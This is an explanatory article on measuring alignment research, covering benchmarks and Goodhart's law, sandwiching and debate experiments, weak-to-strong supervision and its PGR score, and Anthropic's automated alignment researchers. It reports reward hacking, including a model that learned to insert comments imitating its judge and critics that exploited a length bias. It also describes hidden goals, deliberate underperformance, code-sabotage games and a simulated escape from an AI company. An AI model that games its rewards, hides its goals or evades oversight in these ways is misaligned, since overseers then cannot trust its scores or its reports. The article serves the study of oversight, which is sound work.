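# Making AI safety research measurable with deliberately misaligned models, oversight experiments and simulated control games

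## What makes research measurable, and why alignment research was not

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems reliably behave as their developers intend. It deals mostly with systems that are able to do what people want but do something else. Today's language models show mild forms of this. A model asked to fix a program will sometimes write code that passes the tests without really working, which researchers call reward hacking. Many models also flatter users or agree with their mistakes, which is called sycophancy. The larger worry is a more capable model that has a goal of its own, hides it during testing and acts on it when nobody can stop it.

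It is hard to tell whether alignment research is succeeding, and the field has long lacked an agreed measure of progress. Several groups have tried to supply one. They have run experiments in which weak supervisors check strong models, trained models to misbehave on purpose so they can test methods on them, staged contests between attackers and defenders, and had AI agents work on raising safety scores by themselves. These groups are following the example of the rest of machine learning, where researchers in many specialities can say in one line what they are trying to improve.

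### Fields that have a number

In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Sam Marks (2025) of Anthropic calls a research field "numbers-go-up" if its members agree on a score and on which direction counts as progress. People who design the architecture of language models (the internal layout of the network) try to lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Performance engineers try to raise throughput, the amount of work a system gets through per second. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error from a numerical reward, look for training methods that reach a higher average reward in standard environments.

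Perplexity shows why people trust such numbers. A language model reads a text and gives a probability to every word that might come next. Perplexity is the exponential of the negative average log probability that the model gave to the words that actually came next. A model that gave each of those words a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and a perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. In November 2026 OpenAI published the logarithm of perplexity for 13 of its models, all measured on the same body of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, fitted two straight lines to the data. The score fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. People can measure the size of this change even if they disagree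 about its cause.

Marks concedes that perplexity is only a proxy. The real goal of architecture design is perhaps closer to building networks that learn rich representations efficiently, and researchers could deliberately game the score. But he writes that in practice they can treat lower perplexity as the goal itself with little harm.

### What a useful score needs

Machine learning adopted shared benchmarks partly because a funder wanted them. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) traces the practice to DARPA, the US defence research agency, which had spent decades funding machine translation and vision research that made grand promises. In the late 1980s DARPA adopted what is now called the Common Task Framework: everyone gets the same narrow problem and public data, and the organisers score each entry on data the entrants have not seen. A modern benchmark has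 the same parts: a problem, a dataset split in two, a scoring rule and a public ranking. In fields without such a framework, researchers compare their methods with weak rivals, report their own scores and often cannot reproduce one another's results, according to *Common Task Framework For a Critical Evaluation of Scientific Machine Learning Algorithms* (2025).

Scoring research results requires ground truth, a known correct answer to compare each result with. In MNIST, an old benchmark of handwritten digits, each image is labeled with the digit it shows. Measurement also has to be easy enough to repeat after every change, because researchers mostly improve a method by hill-climbing, which means making repeated changes and keeping those that raise the score. The score is nearly always a proxy, something measurable that stands in for a goal researchers can't measure directly. It has to be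 related to that goal, and to stay related as researchers hill-climb.

A hypothetical example shows how that last condition fails. A team is building a detector for dishonest chatbot answers, and it tests twenty versions on 100 answers whose honesty it knows. Suppose the versions are equally good, and each would be right about 70 per cent of the time on a very large set of such answers. On only 100 answers, luck typically moves a score by four or five points either way. If the versions make unrelated errors, the best of the twenty will score about 78 or 79, and the team will keep it and announce a gain that does not exist. The winner would score only about 70 on a held-out test, which is a second set of 100 answers that nobody used for choosing.

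Suppose the team tries one more version, which marks any answer of more than 200 words as dishonest. The people who wrote the examples happened to make the dishonest ones long in both sets, so this detector scores 85 on the first set and 85 on the held-out test. It is useless against a chatbot that lies in short answers. A held-out test guards against luck in the choice of method, but not against a fault in how the examples were made.

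Freiesleben and Zezulka make the same point in terms of inference. A benchmark score supports a claim about performance on fresh data from the same source if the test data are independent of the models, are sampled independently from one distribution, and are numerous enough. Any broader claim needs further argument. For example, researchers long treated ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, as a measure of progress in image classification generally. Justifying that requires showing that success on ImageNet carries over to other collections and that its categories represent the wider task reasonably well.

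Goodhart's law is the general name for this problem, in which a proxy tends to stop tracking the aim once people or systems optimise it. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents, traces the name to the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern usually breaks down when somebody tries to use it for control. The essay uses David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's list of four ways this happens. The team with twenty detectors met the simplest, the regressional kind, in which picking the highest score also picks the luckiest. In the extremal kind, the proxy tracks the goal over the ordinary range but not at the extremes. In the causal kind, the proxy is correlated with the goal but doesn't cause it, so changing the proxy does nothing for the goal. In the adversarial kind, another agent exploits the proxy for its own ends. This matters a great deal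 in alignment, because the system being tested may itself have a motive to game the test.

The damage done by optimising a proxy depends on how large its rare errors are. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) treat the proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy. They distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the proxy further becomes useless, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. They prove that the outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy, that is, on how often very large errors occur. If such errors are common enough, the candidates with the highest scores are mostly those with the largest errors, a process that *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes for the training of AI systems in general. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, dropped the earlier assumption that the discrepancy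 is independent of the goal and found that the result stays the same when both have small tails. A flawed proxy can therefore be safe to optimise for a while, but usually nobody knows the tail in advance.

Held-out tests also become less reliable with reuse. Even if the data stay secret, each published score gives developers a little information about them, which influences the next model. So far, this has rarely been a serious problem: an analysis of more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle found little severe overfitting of this kind. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, give a reason to doubt that this will hold for benchmarks with many criteria, where different weightings produce different winners. If the number of criteria is fixed, the test set has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions, but once the number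 of criteria reaches roughly that logarithm, the test set has to grow with the square root of the number of submissions. For a million submissions, ignoring constants, the logarithm is about 14 and the square root is 1,000.

Allouah and Duchi also attacked four language-model benchmarks. In one setup, the attacker saw results for each task, but only for entries that no earlier entry had beaten on every task. It topped the reused test without deserving to in 95 per cent of trials, compared with 49 per cent when it saw only new overall records. These were deliberate attacks with thousands of submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development. The result is still a problem for safety research, because hardly anyone would reduce safety to a single criterion.

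### Why alignment had no such score

Marks illustrates the state of alignment research with an imaginary conversation. Alice, an alignment researcher, tells Bob that she wants AI systems to robustly behave as their developers intend. Bob asks whether she means stopping people from tricking models into breaking their rules, and she says that problem is related but different. He suggests building detectors for reward hacking and sycophancy and training the faults away. Alice sees those faults as test cases for a general solution. To her, a method that fixed reward hacking but not sycophancy might or might not be progress on alignment, and she would need to know how it worked to tell.

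Alice can count how often a model flatters or cheats, and Chen, Wen and Kirchner note in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* that public benchmarks now cover deception, sycophancy and many other failures. But there is no agreement that improving any of these numbers brings the field closer to its aim.

Alignment research was hard to measure because of what it aims to prevent. An architecture researcher can train a network and directly measure what the field has agreed to care about. The equivalent alignment experiment would give a highly capable model a few thousand real opportunities to escape its developers' control and count the failures, but the first failure might be the catastrophe that the research exists to prevent. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls this "generalization without room for mistakes". Researchers can observe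 a model only where misbehaviour would do little damage, and they have to infer what it would do where the damage could be beyond repair. Carlsmith does not think the inference is hopeless. He is confident that his best friend would not kill him given the chance, though the friend has never had the chance. Engineers also landed people on the moon at the first attempt.

Several things make safety harder to measure in AI. People may be unable to judge complicated behaviour even in a safe setting. As models grow more capable, fewer settings remain safe for testing them. A model may also behave in ways that undermine the test, and its internal workings are mostly opaque.

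Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute reach a similar diagnosis in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. Capabilities researchers can train a model, score it, adjust it and repeat. Alignment researchers can't observe what they most need to know, which is whether a deployed model takes a harmful action of its own accord, so they study proxies and then judge what the results imply. There are no clear criteria for that judgement, and Bowkis and colleagues expect people to make systematic errors. In other sciences, experiments eventually expose such errors. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that an aether carried light waves, until experiments and new theory forced them to give up the idea. But a mistaken belief that an AI system is safe could lead a company to deploy it before anyone finds the error.

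Ground truth is also missing. If investigators look for hidden goals in an ordinary model and find none, they cannot tell whether the model has none or they missed them. When researchers plant a fault in a model, they know what there is to find. Marks proposes scoring auditing tools by how much they help an AI investigator find planted faults. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) have since released 56 models for that purpose in *AuditBench*.

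### What the lack of a score costs

According to Marks, this hurts the field in several ways. The field grows slowly because its members cannot easily explain their work to outsiders, and junior researchers who join are unsure what to work on. Some researchers favour debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, and others favour interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network. Nobody can measure which of these large research approaches is better, so their supporters argue. Most researchers therefore defer to a small group of senior figures, who have limited time to advise projects, disagree with one another and may be wrong. Researchers have no good way to tell whether a project is going well while they are working on it, and learn mainly from how others receive the finished paper.

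Marks writes from experience and offers no data on how much any of this slows the field. Richard Ngo, replying to him, saw most of the list as signs of a healthy young science. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* sorts research into "number go up" domains, where a single score measures progress; ordinary empirical science, such as biology; and conceptual work, such as philosophy, where people can only think and argue. Biologists have no single score, but they can check whether an experiment was well run and whether its interpretation predicts the next result, and they usually agree in the end. Carlsmith places much of alignment research in the empirical group and worries most about the conceptual part. If he is right, the lack of a score makes alignment research slower and more contentious to judge, but researchers can still correct mistakes in a good part of it.

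### Two uses of a score

A commenter on *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* works on AI control, the study of ways to prevent harm even from a hostile model. The commenter distinguished between a score that people might use to direct research now and one they might use to judge and reduce risk later, when developers have systems that pose a real danger.

A score used to direct research only has to rank methods correctly more often than not, and a mistake wastes some months of work. When a score is used to judge a dangerous system, its absolute value matters, and the system may be trying to pass the test. A tool that finds 60 per cent of planted faults is probably better than one that finds 50 per cent, but neither figure is the probability that a particular model is safe.

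Perplexity, which has guided the design of language models for years, has recently undergone the same change of use. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed it as a common yardstick between companies that could inform shared safety standards and the pacing of AI development. A week later, Vladimir Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated how much more capable models become at constant perplexity, through better post-training and other methods. Among models with public weights, a general index of capability rose 52 per cent as fast at constant perplexity as it did for the best models overall. If the same holds for the leading companies' private models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Perplexity would remain just as useful for designing architectures, but a regulator who relied on it would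 miss about half of the growth in capability.

The commenter thought that control research's main advantage over alignment research was in the second use. A control test mostly measures what a model can do when it tries to cause harm, and researchers can repeat it on each new model. An alignment test has to establish what the model would choose to do. The advantage shrinks if a model can deliberately underperform, because its score then understates the danger. For now, the commenter recommended improving safety techniques against a stand-in for the eventual measure while also improving the measure itself, so that it is ready by the time anyone has to rely on it.

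## Oversight experiments with sandwiching and debate

AI companies train chatbots partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which raters compare answers and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. This depends on raters being able to tell a good answer from a bad one, which will get harder as models take on work that few people understand. Scalable oversight refers to ways for people or weaker models to supervise a system that is more knowledgeable or capable than they are.

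Scalable oversight methods are hard to test. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that people, by definition, struggle to evaluate the tasks that call for scalable oversight. But someone has to know the right answers to score the judge. An experiment therefore needs a judge who knows less than the model and an experimenter who knows more or at least has an answer key.

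### Placing the model between novices and experts

Ajeya Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, proposed an oversight experiment that can be run with existing systems. Researchers choose a task at which a model is better than ordinary people but worse than specialists. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the specialists, who then grade the result. The design is now called sandwiching because the model's ability lies between those of the two groups.

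Cotra's example is medical advice. A language model has absorbed more medical research than any doctor could read, along with debunked studies and much uninformed writing from social media. Suppose doctors would approve 60 per cent of its answers when patients simply ask, and 95 per cent after doctors had trained it (both figures are invented). A group with no medical training then tries to get better answers from the model without help from doctors or textbooks. They might ask each question in several ways and keep only the answers that stay the same. Once they believe their method works, they give the answers to doctors to judge. If the doctors approve 85 per cent, the method has recovered 25 of the 35 missing percentage points. If they approve only 60 per cent, the group was wrong to trust its method, but nobody has been harmed. The aim is to find methods that novices can get right the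 first time, because no experts will be able to check the answers of a sufficiently advanced model.

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports the first test, a simplified version run at Anthropic. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the specialists. One task used MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions that often need specialised knowledge. The other used QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit that was too short for reading a story. Five people worked on each task. They answered 100 questions with the model's help and then a different 100 without it. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

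| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57 | 49 |
| Model alone, asked directly | 57 | 59 |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 66 | 67 |
| People with the model | 75 | 77 |
| People with the model, votes combined | 78 | 86 |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90 | 94 |

People working with the model did better than either the people or the model alone. They learned to trust its facts and distrust its arithmetic, and some asked about each option separately, restarting the conversation each time to see whether the model contradicted itself. But they also became overconfident on the exam questions. The model's help raised their accuracy by 18 points and their average confidence by 26, from 54 to 80 per cent. Even when the combined vote was at the highest possible confidence, it was right only 81 per cent of the time. Overconfidence is a serious weakness in an oversight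 method, since the novices have to decide for themselves when an answer is safe to rely on.

The result also depends on who counts as a novice. Bowman and colleagues excluded one of the five participants on each task, because those two scored 84 and 89 per cent unaided and so knew more than the model. The design requires such exclusions, but they make it harder to see when the model's help is useless. Novices also learn, and in one experiment in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), raters improved over time until AI assistance no longer helped them. A gain of 18 points therefore depends on who the participants were and how much practice they had, so researchers cannot compare it across studies the way they compare perplexity.

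### Debate about a hidden text

In Bowman's experiment, the novices had to find the model's mistakes themselves, whereas in debate a second model tries to point them out. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018, in the hope that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a judge who would never find a flaw alone may still recognise it when the other debater points it out. In the full proposal, developers train the debaters by rewarding whichever one the judge believes. Most experiments have skipped this training and instructed existing models to debate.

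*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) used a debate format that many later studies have copied. Each question has two possible answers, one of them correct, and two copies of a model are each assigned one to defend. In each of three rounds, the copies write up to 150 words each at the same time, having read everything from the earlier rounds. The judge then reads the transcript and picks an answer. The paper compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model defends an assigned answer while the judge asks it questions. The assigned answer is wrong half of the time.

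The questions again came from QuALITY, but this time the judges never saw the story. The debaters had the full text, and software marked each of their quotations as genuine or unverified. Human judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60 per cent of the time. Their accuracy was 78 per cent with a consultant and 88 per cent with a debate. Language-model judges scored 48, 54 and 76 per cent in the same three conditions, and a model that could read the story scored about 92 per cent.

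Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive, for example by generating 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that a separate model rated most likely to persuade the judge. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. Persuasiveness can be measured without an answer key, so if the pattern held everywhere, researchers could train debaters to win more often and expect judges to choose the correct answer more often as well.

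There is good reason to doubt that this result holds everywhere. The debaters knew more than the judge only because the experimenters had hidden a text from the judge. The text contained a passage that settled the question, and a debater could quote it with a guarantee that the quotation was real. A quotation would not give a judge the skill to follow a mathematical proof. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that future models may surpass their supervisors in reasoning rather than in access to information. They add that without the quotation tool, a debater with the wrong answer could have invented a different story.

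### Debate when nothing is hidden

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how much of the gain came from the hidden text. They used nine sets of questions. Three came with an article that only the debaters could read, and the other six, which included mathematics, logic and graduate-level science, had nothing hidden. Copies of Gemini Pro 1.5 debated, and four models of different strength judged.

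When the article was hidden from the judges, debate helped all but the weakest of them, compared with answering unaided. All the judges did better still when they could read the article. On the text questions with nothing hidden, the gain mostly disappeared. Debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), but its effect on Gemini Pro 1.0 was not statistically significant (p = 0.1). The weakest judge, Gemma 7B, did worse with a debate than without one, as did Gemini Pro 1.5 when it judged copies of itself. Much of debate's apparent benefit in the earlier work therefore seems to have come from passing on information that the judge was not allowed to read.

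Debate did beat consultancy on all nine sets, but Kenton and colleagues call consultancy a weak baseline because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. They also compared versions in which the consultant, or one of the debaters, defended the answer it would have chosen itself. The consultant persuaded the judge about equally often whether it had chosen correctly or not. With an opponent present, the judge rejected wrong choices much more often, though it also rejected more of the correct ones. This may be debate's most useful effect for training, because a judge who rewards confident mistakes teaches the model to make more of them.

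### Attempts at a common scale

These studies used different tasks, judges and baselines, so their accuracies cannot be used to rank the methods. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, argue that judge accuracy is the wrong measure. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet could choose which side to defend on a sample of school mathematics problems, it defended the correct answer more than 90 per cent of the time. A judge who believed whatever the model said would therefore be right just as often while providing no oversight.

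Their alternative, the agent score difference, measures how much better a model does by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood. The experimenters run each question twice. In one run the model argues for the true answer, and afterwards the judge gives that answer a probability, p(true). In the other run the model argues for the false answer, and the judge gives that one a probability, p(false). Then

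agent score difference = log p(true) − log p(false).

If a truthful model persuades the judge to give its answer a probability of 0.8, and a lying model persuades the judge to give its answer 0.6, the difference between the natural logarithms is about 0.29. The two probabilities need not add up to one, because they come from separate conversations. A credulous judge gives 1 in both cases and scores zero. When two identical debaters speak simultaneously, the judge sees the same transcript in both runs, and the measure becomes equivalent to scoring the judge's answers.

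Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tried this on 100 school mathematics problems with a small model, GPT-4o-mini, as judge. Some of the stronger models had a calculator, which the judge lacked. The scoring used squared errors instead of logarithms, with a maximum of 2. Four versions of debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, four versions of consultancy scored between 0.28 and 0.37, and a judge that ignored the other models scored 1.24. Debate therefore beat consultancy by at least 1.0 but beat the unaided judge by less than 0.2. A judge that can already answer most of the questions gets a high score under any sensible method, so only the difference from the unaided judge's score is informative.

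The measure works for any method that ends with a judge's verdict, so it could serve as a shared benchmark. It requires questions with known answers and models that argue for falsehoods when the experimenter instructs them to. These models may be less effective at deceiving the judge than a model whose own goals favor deception.

Even a good score today leaves open whether a method will keep working as models improve. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, addressed this with Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare their strength. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which supervises, and a Houdini, which tries to get past it. If their ratings are G and H, the Guard wins with probability

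1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

A Guard with the same rating as its opponent has an even chance of winning, and one rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues had many models play both roles and compared their ratings in each game with their general ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They expected skill at a game to stay flat until a model was capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, then level off.

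The lines differed greatly between games. On one set of debate questions, stronger models made better judges but hardly better debaters, which is what a supervisor would want. In a game about hiding malicious code in a program, attackers improved faster with general ability than inspectors did, mainly because stronger attackers more often wrote malicious code that worked. Their working code was no harder to detect.

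Engels and colleagues then calculated how often oversight would succeed if a trusted model supervised a slightly stronger one, which in turn supervised a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. With the best number of steps and a total gap of 400 points in general rating, the success rate was 51.7 per cent in debate, 13.5 per cent in the party game Mafia, 10.0 per cent in the code game and 9.4 per cent in a simulated escape from an AI company. They compare these rates with safety limits for other technologies, such as the US requirement that damage to a reactor's core be rarer than once in 10,000 years of operation.

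The study is meant to produce a score that could be used to judge risk, but its numbers depend too much on the games for that. A judge choosing between two answers can be right half the time by guessing, which may explain part of debate's lead. In the escape game, a third model narrated what happened, so the model trying to escape, called Houdini, needed only a plan that made a good story. The debate results also differed on another set of questions, BoolQ, where the judges' ratings barely rose with general ability. The study does offer a way to test whether a given game favours the supervisor or the supervised model as both improve.

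### Results from 2026

Most recent work no longer hides a text from the judge. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved programming problems or visual puzzles. A critic, the same model in another role, said whether it agreed with the solution and why. Neither role was assigned a position to defend. A weaker judge saw the problem, the solution and the arguments, and marked the solution right or wrong. Elasky and colleagues scored the judges with macro-F1, which weights right and wrong solutions equally, so a judge gains little by approving everything.

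Debate raised the score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models, compared with hearing only the solver's defence, mainly because judges stopped approving wrong solutions. Most of this gain came from a single critique, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable. Debate made no difference in the other two pairings. The stronger model could solve more problems than the judge in all five, so a real gap in ability was not enough for debate to help. In the two pairings that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but the result adds to the concern about artificial gaps, because a stronger model may help a judge only if it is also better at recognising errors.

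Many debates are also artificial because the debaters are assigned positions. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) instead uses only expert-level questions on which two strong models disagree when they answer independently. It then compares debate with a procedure in which the two models work together to find the truth.

Human judges further complicate debate experiments because they often have opinions before the debate begins. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) recruited people with strong prior beliefs to judge claims about COVID-19. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, also studied the effect of prior beliefs, with 507 people and ten little-known scientific and technological developments. About half of the participants started with a false general belief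 about their topic. They chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The debaters' advantage over the participants was greater knowledge of the subject rather than access to a hidden text.

With debate, the judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent (p = 0.028). It barely changed with consultancy, going from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. When Carro and colleagues combined the judges' verdicts in a vote weighted by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent. This is the best evidence so far that debate can help people judge claims despite a gap in knowledge, but the effect is modest. The judges started below the 50 per cent expected from guessing because the study deliberately included people with false beliefs. With roughly a hundred judges in each condition, a final score of 57.6 per cent is hard to distinguish from guessing.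 Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves without having specialists check them, so the answer key is less certain than that of a mathematics test.

The same debates affected weaker AI judges differently. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85 to 90 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85 to 79 (not quite a significant change), and that of the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72 to 48. The facts were probably in the models' training data, so most of these judges had little to learn from the debates and could only be persuaded to abandon correct answers. Researchers often use AI judges as cheap substitutes for people, but on this evidence they cannot assume that a method that helps AI judges will also help people, or the reverse.

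Experiments that only instruct models to debate still provide little evidence of how models would behave after being trained to win. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge had no answer key, and the researchers used theirs only to measure accuracy. In ordinary training, with no critic, the model's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. Without the answer key, the rising reward would have looked like progress. The model had learned to insert comments that imitated the judge, and these appeared in about 90 per cent of its answers less than a third of the way through training.

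Kenton and colleagues then trained the same model to act as both solver and critic, rewarding the critic whenever the judge rejected a solution. Accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent for a model trained directly on the correct answers. Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between those two baselines. This measure, called performance gap recovered, comes from research on weak models as teachers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. Developers working on a task without an answer key would not know when to stop training, so they need a method whose accuracy does not collapse if they train for too long.

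This success depended on limiting critiques to 150 words. In early runs without the limit, the critic wrote more and more and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured long answers. Kenton and colleagues think that players trained through debate will exploit the judge unless developers restrain them. The drawback of the limit is that some errors take more than 150 words to explain.

The two models in this experiment differed in ability, but the gap was small and the models were closely related. The stronger model started slightly behind the judge and overtook it during training. People supervising a system far more capable than they are may be fooled in ways that an experiment with two versions of Gemini would not show. Kenton and colleagues accept this, but note that companies may well use each generation of models to judge the next, in which case the experiment is close to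 what developers would do.

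## Weak-to-strong supervision and the performance gap recovered

Oversight experiments with people are slow to run and hard to repeat, because participants differ and learn as they go. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) replaced the people with a small language model. This gave researchers a score they could compute for any pair of models in a few hours. In April 2026, Anthropic reported what happened when AI agents tried to raise that score by themselves.

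### A weak model as the teacher

If people train a superhuman model on their own judgements of its work, some of those judgements will be wrong. Nobody can yet test how such a model would respond, so Burns and colleagues studied an analogy in which a small model, standing in for the people, supervises a much larger one, standing in for the superhuman model. Sandwiching also has a less capable supervisor oversee a model, but it needs human volunteers.

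A large model trained on a smaller model's labels might learn to copy the smaller model's mistakes. Researchers hope it will do better by using abilities it gained from its original training on text. For example, a small model that labels film reviews as positive or negative might often misclassify sarcastic ones. A larger model that can already detect sarcasm might infer from the labels that the task is to judge the reviewer's opinion, and then classify the sarcastic reviews correctly. The labels would only indicate which of the larger model's existing abilities to use.

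The experiment needs a task with known answers. First, researchers fine-tune the small model, training it further on correct answers for that one task, and have it label a fresh set of examples. Next, they fine-tune the large model, the student, on those imperfect labels. Finally, they fine-tune another copy of the large model on the correct answers to find out how well it can do with perfect supervision. Burns and colleagues call this copy's performance the ceiling.

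### How the score works

The performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance between teacher and ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − weak teacher) / (fully supervised student − weak teacher).

If a teacher is right 60 per cent of the time and the ceiling is 80 per cent (both figures are invented), a student that reaches 64.6 per cent has gained 4.6 of the 20 available points, so its PGR is 0.23. A student that reaches 79.4 per cent has a PGR of 0.97. A student that only matches its teacher has a PGR of 0, and one that does worse has a negative PGR.

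A student can have a high PGR and still make many mistakes. The student with a PGR of 0.97 in this example gets a fifth of the questions wrong, because that is nearly the best the large model can do. PGR is also unstable when the teacher's accuracy is close to the ceiling. On a test of 1,000 questions, chance typically moves a student's accuracy by about 1.5 points either way. That changes the PGR by about 0.07 if the gap between teacher and ceiling is 20 points, and by about 0.3 if the gap is five points.

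Studies may also measure from different lower baselines. The 45 per cent figure for debate training in Kenton and colleagues' experiment was measured from a model trained without a critic, not from a weak teacher, so it can't be compared with the figures below. Calculating PGR also requires the correct answers, since the ceiling comes from training on them.

### The first results

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest. They tested the models on 22 sets of text questions on subjects such as ethics and common sense, a collection of chess puzzles, and the data OpenAI used to train ChatGPT's reward models, which predict the answer a person would prefer from several options.

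Student models nearly always did better than their teachers. On the text questions, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. In chess, students recovered over 40 per cent when the teacher was almost as large as the student, but close to nothing when the teacher was very small. When trained as reward models on the ChatGPT data, they usually recovered about 10 per cent and almost never more than 20 per cent. This result was the least encouraging and probably the most relevant, because companies use reward models to train their chatbots.

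Burns and colleagues improved results on the text questions by changing the training objective to also reward the student for confidence in its own answers, even where they contradicted the teacher's. EleutherAI, a group that studies open models, explains that the simplest version averages the teacher's label with the student's current prediction. If the teacher gives a statement a 70 per cent chance of being true and the student classifies it as false, then with equal weights the student trains towards 35 per cent. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the change raised the typical PGR from about 25 per cent to nearly 80 per cent.

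No method worked in every setting. The confidence term slightly hurt smaller students. Training a chain of progressively larger models, each teaching the next, helped in chess but barely on the text questions and not at all on the ChatGPT data. EleutherAI later repeated the basic experiment with a Qwen model of half a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) teaching a Llama model of eight billion. The student beat its teacher on all 21 datasets where there was room to improve. But most of EleutherAI's attempts to improve the student further failed, and even the confidence term gave only weak signs of a benefit (it helped on 16 of 21 datasets, p = 0.135). Differences between models may explain this, since the term had helped most when the student was far larger than its teacher.

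Training for too long was another problem. When the gap between the models was large, the student's accuracy often rose and then fell during the first pass through the data, as it began to pick up the teacher's mistakes. On the text questions, stopping at the best moment raised PGR by 15 percentage points, but Burns and colleagues needed the correct answers to find that moment, so they called this cheating and did not count it as a method. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a theoretical analysis, also found that students should avoid training too long on weak labels, and that the teacher's quality limits what they can achieve.

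Burns and colleagues also give two reasons why the experiment may be easier than supervising a superhuman model. First, a superhuman model trained on so much human writing will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so it could easily learn to reproduce human errors. Today's large models have had no comparable training in imitating small ones. Second, the large models' training data includes many human discussions of the topics they are tested on, whereas superhuman knowledge may never have appeared in any text and may be harder to draw out. Both differences would make PGR higher in the experiment than with a superhuman model.

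### Anthropic's automated researchers

Weak-to-strong supervision is unusual among alignment problems because a program can score the result, as PGR, without human judgement. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues call such problems outcome-gradable, and they chose this one to test whether AI agents could do alignment research by themselves. Their automated alignment researchers (AARs) proposed methods, wrote the code, ran the experiments and decided what to try next.

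The teacher was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat, with half a billion parameters, and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, with four billion. The two differ substantially in ability, and both are small enough that a training run takes under two hours. Wen and colleagues built three datasets of questions with two possible answers. Each dataset had one test set that resembled the training data and one that differed from it.

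| Dataset | What the models judge | Second test set |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | Which of two replies is better | Comparisons from two other benchmarks |
| Mathematics | Whether a solution is correct | Problems from AIME, a US competition |
| Coding | Whether a program is correct | Harder problems from the same collection |

For comparison, two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods. The simplest trained the student on all of the teacher's labels, and another used only the labels the teacher was confident about. A third used the strong model's own answers and no teacher. In the fourth, the strong model learned to write critiques that helped the teacher judge. The best method reached a PGR of 0.23 on the chat data.

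Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same data. Each had its own isolated computing environment, and they shared findings on a forum and exchanged code. Wen and colleagues removed the correct answers from these environments. An agent tested a method by sending predictions to a separate server, which returned a PGR. The agents could do this as often as they liked. After five days and a combined 800 hours of work, they had reached a PGR of 0.97. Computing and use of the model cost about $18,000.

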